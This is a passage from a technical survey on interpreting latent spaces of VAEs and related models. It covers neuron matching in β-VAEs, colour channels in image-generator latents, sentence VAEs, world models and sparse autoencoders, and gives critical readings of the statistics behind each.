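Gene lists and ECG measurements depend on people having words for what they find. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* avoided this by comparing latent coordinates with neurons. The researchers used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on the same photographs and tested whether single coordinates matched single neurons.

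A separate regression predicted each neuron's firing rate from the latent coordinates. The neuron's alignment score was high if one coordinate received most of the weight and low if the weight was spread over many. This resembles the completeness score of DCI, with neurons in place of known factors. The model that the researchers examined most closely had 11 informative coordinates. One neuron responded mainly to the coordinate for gender and another to the one for smiling.

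The β-VAEs scored higher than all the alternatives, including ordinary VAEs, plain autoencoders, principal component analysis, networks trained to recognise faces and a handcrafted model of face shape and appearance. To set an upper limit, the researchers scored small groups of neurons against the whole set. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ significantly from this limit, although this does not prove that the two are equal.

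The most informative test replaced the firing rates with linear mixtures of them. The mixtures contain much the same information, but the β-VAEs' scores fell sharply. The match therefore depends on the individual neurons, not only on the space they span. A linear probe that uses all the neurons would not detect this difference.

The study also compared 400 β-VAEs trained with 40 values of β. Duan and colleagues' method ranks models without labels, by how well their training runs agree. Models that ranked higher also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96. The relationship held among models with the same β, so changes in β do not fully explain it. This is unusually good evidence that coordinates that recur across training runs can correspond to something outside the model.

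A coordinate called "age" and its matching neuron could both be responding to skin texture, so the match does not confirm the name. On average, only 32% of participants chose the winning name for a coordinate, against about 12% expected by chance, so some coordinates matched neurons more convincingly than they matched words.

The match also does not show that the coordinates cover everything the brain represents. In a related study of people, *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* reports that its learned coordinates did not seem to capture fine details, such as the size and relative position of the eyes and nose. Earlier work had found that the face areas of the primate brain represent these details.

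### What the successful readings share

The successful readings rely on simplified data. The Ising model has one dominant factor, a median beat removes the variation between heartbeats, and the face models represented only one kind of object. Only the gene study restricted the decoder; the other studies made the latent space easier to read mainly by limiting the variation in the data. These results are weak evidence that a VAE trained on whole ECG recordings or cluttered photographs would be equally readable. With microscope images, the regions of a latent map are often easier to interpret than its axes.

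Outside measurements are better evidence for a coordinate's name than a convincing traversal. Heart rate is a safe name for coordinate 10 of the 2022 ECG model because software measured the rate separately. The checks also worked because the researchers knew which quantities to try. This limits discovery, since the best-supported names belong to quantities that people could already measure. Coordinate 10 of the Boston model may be more valuable to a cardiologist because it has no standard counterpart, but further experiments are needed to find out what it represents.

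A statistical test is much less convincing when it uses the data that trained the model. David named coordinate 33, one of 64 in the survey model described earlier, "opinion strength" after comparing people with very high and very low values. The high group gave about 63 more extreme answers and 73 fewer neutral ones, out of roughly 1,144 answers per person. The VAE had been trained on summaries of these people's answers, so some difference between the two groups was to be expected. He had also picked coordinate 33 because it varied most.

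Comparing only the extremes also makes a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the two groups are the top and bottom tenths, about 206 people each. A correlation of 0.1 between the coordinate and the number of extreme answers would then typically give p < 0.001. David reports a standardised difference above 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect. With these groups, a correlation of about 0.23 would produce a difference that large, and the coordinate would then account for only about 5% of the variation in extreme answers.

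"Opinion strength" may still be the right name. A better test would be to withhold some of each person's answers, encode the rest, and check whether coordinate 33 predicts how extreme the withheld answers are. Repeating this with new people and a retrained model would show whether the name applies beyond the original survey.

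## Latent spaces inside large image, language and world models

Many VAEs are now components of larger systems in which another network uses the latent coordinates. Designers usually choose the latent space to suit that network rather than to make it easy for people to interpret.

### Image generators

Most current image generators work in two stages, as *Generative modelling in latent space* explains. Designers first train an autoencoder to compress images into latent points. They then freeze it and train a second network, often a diffusion model, to turn random noise into latent points like those of real images. The autoencoder's decoder converts each generated point into pixels.

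The VAE of the original Stable Diffusion turns a 512 × 512 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid with four layers, called channels, so each position has four values. The grid holds 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image, and each position roughly describes an 8 × 8 pixel block.

Older VAEs compress the whole image into a single vector. A grid of vectors better suits diffusion models, whose architecture exploits the relationships between neighbouring positions. Tighter compression would remove this structure, so designers leave some redundancy in the latents. The latents look like noisy, low-resolution pictures with distorted colours, in which an animal is often recognisable. But the vector at any one position doesn't capture what the image depicts, and *Generative modelling in latent space* calls such latents "advanced pixels".

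The KL term has little effect in these models. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, say its weight is around one millionth because a full-strength term would remove too much detail. At such a low weight, posteriors are very narrow and the model is close to a plain autoencoder. The prior no longer indicates where images lie in the latent space, so decoding a random draw from it usually gives nothing recognisable. The pressure that aligns latent axes with principal directions grows with the KL weight, β, so it also almost disappears.

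The decoder's training also makes inspection harder. The decoder is trained both to reproduce the original pixels and to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, so it learns to add plausible texture. A reconstruction of a field can look identical to the original side by side, but flipping between the two reveals many differences in the grass. A sharp detail in a decoded image may therefore not be encoded in the latent space.

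Latent grids have also gained channels. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use 4, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Z-Image use 16, and FLUX.2 uses 32. If each side of the image still shrinks by a factor of eight, 32 channels give 131,072 values for a 512-pixel image. Other designs combine a coarser grid with more channels, which leaves fewer positions to inspect but more values to interpret at each. LTX-Video and GAIA-2 shrink each side by a factor of 32, and DCAE by a factor of up to 64.

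### Reading colour from single channels

Researchers have had most success with colour. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) encoded 300 single-colour images and averaged each latent channel over the grid. Three principal components accounted for over 99% of the variance. The first drew mainly on channels 1 and 2 and correlated with brightness at 0.72. The other two drew mainly on channels 3 and 4, and the hues formed a circle in the plane of these two components.

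Arias and colleagues then encoded 80 grey images of simple shapes, set some channels to zero and measured how much structure remained after decoding. On a scale from 0% with no channels to 100% with all four, channel 1 alone recovered 72% and channel 4 alone 56%. Channel 4 therefore carries shape as well as colour, so calling it "orange–blue" would be misleading. This contradicts *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024), which found that all four channels contribute to colour but concluded that colour and spatial layout seem independent.

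The percentages are less reliable than they look. The paper reports a score of 4.34% for channel 3, but the score calculated from the paper's own similarity values is about 0.5%. Channel 3 alone also reconstructed the grey shapes with a lower squared error than all four channels together (0.062 against 0.072). How much a channel seems to matter therefore depends on the measure used to compare images.

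Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, found a similar arrangement in FLUX.1. Three components accounted for all the variance among 400 solid-colour images. One runs from dark to light. In the plane of the other two, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. Partway through generation, they used this description to predict an object's final colour without running the decoder, and to change that colour. They saw similar arrangements in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

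Solid-colour images differ only in colour, so they can't show what else changes along these directions. Santamaria and colleagues instead used natural images and added the same amount to one latent channel at every position. Small shifts changed only the colour, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. A single channel usually affected a mixture of colours, and several channels often had similar effects.

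Autoencoders with only three channels were an exception. One channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent colours, such as blue and yellow. The same split appeared in plain autoencoders, which have no posterior to align their axes, so the diagonal posterior can't be the only cause.

For the larger models, Santamaria and colleagues shifted each channel in turn, measured the colour change in seven reference objects, and calculated the three main directions of change. Steering FLUX.1 with these directions raised its accuracy on a set of numerically specified colours from 6% to 81%. On a second set, its accuracy was 43%, compared with 48% for a competing method. The experiment is good evidence that the directions control colour, but it doesn't show how well they work by themselves, because the method also learns from measured results how far to move.

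Adding a constant to a channel makes colour easy to find because every position has a colour. It reveals little about whether an image shows a dog or a cat, which depends on the pattern across many positions.

### Sentence VAEs

A sentence VAE still compresses its whole input into one vector. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) describes Optimus, a representative design that uses two language models, BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. The decoder receives the latent vector as an extra input in every layer. Because the decoder can also predict each word from the words before it, it may ignore the latent vector, and the posterior may collapse.

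Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, trained an Optimus-based model on short explanatory statements. The model also received labels for each phrase's role, such as subject or verb, so the results don't show how a VAE would organise sentences without them. To limit posterior collapse, Zhang repeatedly raised the KL weight from 0 to 1 and stopped rewarding the model for reducing a coordinate's KL divergence below a threshold.

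A traversal from "an automobile is a kind of vehicle" gave sentences about cars and airplanes, mostly with the same structure. An interpolation from a sentence about a beach ball to one about an atom passed through sentences about a pool table, a balloon, a magnet, a neutron and a proton, each described as "a kind of" object or particle. But in an interpolation between two sentences with different structures, one step decoded to "1 in 6000 is equal to 27 in 10 years". GPT-2 can write fluent English from almost any latent point, so a well-formed sentence is not evidence that real data lie nearby.

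Latent arithmetic gave mixed results. Adding the vectors for "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" produced sentences such as "animals produce milk". Zhang interprets this to mean that sentences with animals as their subject share a region of the latent space. But this output lost "require" and "survival", which both inputs contained. Over many pairs, addition preserved some features less than half the time.

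Subtracting the latent vectors of two sentences about water produced sentences about quartz and rocks. Zhang counts this as a loss of control, but subtraction cancels whatever two vectors have in common, so water should disappear if it has a consistent direction in the latent space.

For more precise control, Zhang trained a decision tree to separate sentences with "causes" from sentences with "means", then changed the coordinates that the tree used, one at a time. The sentence "fire causes chemical change" passed through "smoke can cause harm to organisms" before becoming "fire means chemical change" at the eighth change. Further changes produced "waste means igneous metal" and finally "fire is corrosive". In a test on 100 sentences, 71% of the results had the intended verb, but this figure does not measure whether the rest of the sentence stayed intact.

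Zhang also used classifiers to measure how well the latent space separates different kinds of sentence:

| Distinction | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "causes" or "means" as the verb | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| "water" or "something" as an argument | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Conditional or simple statement | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The highest accuracy is the least convincing. If a classifier misses 52% of a class and is still right 95% of the time, that class can make up at most a tenth of the data, so always guessing the other class would be right at least 90% of the time.

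Plots of these spaces can also mislead by showing overlap between groups that are well separated. In a later experiment, Zhang trained an additional network to pull sentences with the same subject together. Groups that had overlapped in a t-SNE plot then had clear boundaries, but a nearest-neighbour classifier had already been 97.2% accurate before this training and improved only to 97.9%.

### World models

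A world model predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so the agent can practise on predictions instead of in the real environment. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber used a VAE to compress each frame of a car-racing game into a latent point with 32 coordinates, and a second network to predict the next point.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents train the encoder and the predictor together. In DreamerV2 (2020), the latent state consists of a memory of earlier frames and actions and 32 discrete variables with 32 possible values each. These variables can carry at most 32 × ln 32, or about 111 nats, which is little information for a video frame but still allows about 10⁴⁸ different states.

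The prior in these models is predicted from the model's memory rather than being a fixed Gaussian, so the KL term penalizes only information that could not be predicted from memory. A wall that has been in view for several frames may not need to be encoded in the discrete variables, because the decoder can reconstruct it from memory. Someone who inspects only the discrete variables could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the wall.

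Decoding a series of predicted states gives a short video of the model's predictions, which makes some errors easy to spot, such as an object that vanishes. But the decoder and the network that chooses actions use the latent state separately, so the agent may ignore a large object that the decoder draws clearly, or act on something in memory that the decoded frame doesn't show.

The reconstruction error also doesn't account for what matters for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their VAE for one game reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls, while their VAE for the racing game missed relevant road tiles.

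To learn what an agent relies on, researchers have to change its latent state and observe its actions, as Bairouk and colleagues did with steering commands. In a Dreamer agent, they could change the value of a discrete variable and record how the probability of each action changes. Decoding the original and altered states would help identify what changed, though the altered state might never occur in practice.

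### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has more latent units than its input has numbers, but keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Researchers call these units features and usually train the autoencoder on activations inside another network, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common version computes

features = ReLU(W × input + b)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of the features, and training minimises

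loss = squared error + λ × (sum of the features)

There is no prior, random draw or KL term. The second part of the loss is a penalty that favours particular axes, which a standard Gaussian prior does not. An input with features (1, 0) has a penalty of λ, while one with features (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, has a penalty of 1.41λ. A pattern that recurs in the data therefore tends to get its own feature. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, which the penalty does not guarantee.

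Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to the latents of audio autoencoders, including the VAE of the music generator DiffRhythm. They trained sparse autoencoders with 2,048 to 16,384 features on about 31 hours of music. Linear probes then predicted three properties of the sound from the features:

| Property | Number of classes | Accuracy |
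|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Loudness | 20 | 0.17–0.63 |
| Timbre | 20 | 0.17–0.46 |

Pitch is easy to read from the features. The lower scores for loudness and timbre are harder to judge, because the classes cover equal ranges rather than equal numbers of sounds, so always guessing the largest class might score fairly well. Paek and colleagues report no probes on the original latents, so the results don't show whether the sparse autoencoder made any of these properties easier to find.

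Some of these autoencoders were not very sparse. For DiffRhythm, between 65% and 98% of features were at zero. At 65%, even the smallest dictionary would have about 700 features active at once, too many to give a person a readable description of a moment of music.

Comparable work on the latents of image VAEs is hard to find. *CASL* (2026), for example, instead trains a sparse autoencoder on activations inside the diffusion model. It uses labels to match selected features with human-defined concepts, then tests the match by changing the features. This method checks for known concepts but does not reveal unexpected ones.

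### Adding a KL term to a sparse autoencoder

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested whether ideas from VAEs could improve sparse autoencoders. They used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, as it processed simple children's stories. Their standard model keeps only the K largest features for each input. The variational version adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature before this selection, and its loss includes a KL term that pulls the features' means towards zero. Baker and Li expected the noise to push features apart and make them easier to interpret.

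The most obvious effect was that the variational model used fewer features, though the size of the drop depends on the count. The standard model had 6,970 living features, meaning ones that were active at least sometimes, and the variational model had 1,227, or 82% fewer. In the paper's separate analysis of 20,000 activations, the counts were 1,153 and 842, a difference of only 27%.

It reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Its best score was higher, at 0.21 against 0.05, in a test that removes features linked to a misleading correlation, such as one between gender and profession. In a test of whether removing the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected, the best scores were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.24. Baker and Li found no large difference in how interpretable individual features were, and they suspect that the greater independence comes from having fewer features.

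The fixed noise may explain much of the loss. Suppose the model has 8,192 features, keeps the largest 256, and nearly all of the means are zero. Noise alone would then put the cut-off at about 1.9. A weak feature with a mean of 1 would pass it only 19% of the time. A strong feature with a mean of 4 would pass it 98% of the time, but would add 8 nats to the KL term.

An ordinary VAE avoids this problem by learning a smaller standard deviation for the coordinates it needs. Baker and Li conclude that variational methods are not a promising direction for sparse autoencoders, but they tested only the first layer of one small language model, with fixed noise. They also mention another variational design, VSEase, which handles sparsity differently.

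### How the inspection effort compares

Suppose a person spends 30 seconds on each item:

| Latent space | Items | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with one vector per image | 32 coordinates | 16 minutes |
| DreamerV2 | 1,024 values of discrete variables | 8.5 hours |
| Standard sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M | 6,970 living features | 58 hours |
| Stable Diffusion, 512-pixel image | 16,384 grid values | 137 hours |
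| Largest audio sparse autoencoder | 16,384 features | 137 hours |

The Stable Diffusion decoder treats different positions in the latent grid in much the same way, so one can quickly study the four channels instead of inspecting every value. This is enough to learn something about brightness and colour, but the content of an image lies in patterns across the grid, and there are far too many to list.

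The 16 minutes for the VAE do not include inspecting pairs of coordinates, which would take about four more hours. Understanding a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction doesn't require inspecting pairs, because its decoder adds up the contributions of its features. The larger network may still combine the features in complicated ways afterwards.

A long list is more practical when the question concerns a single input. With K = 64, a person has to look up only 64 features, which takes about half an hour, but with K = 512 it takes more than four hours.

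Sparse autoencoders could also help with rare cases, since a feature may respond to one unusual pattern and nothing else. Finding that feature requires a large sample. If it is active for one input in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 has only an 18% chance of including such an input. If the sample includes none, the feature looks the same as one that never responds.
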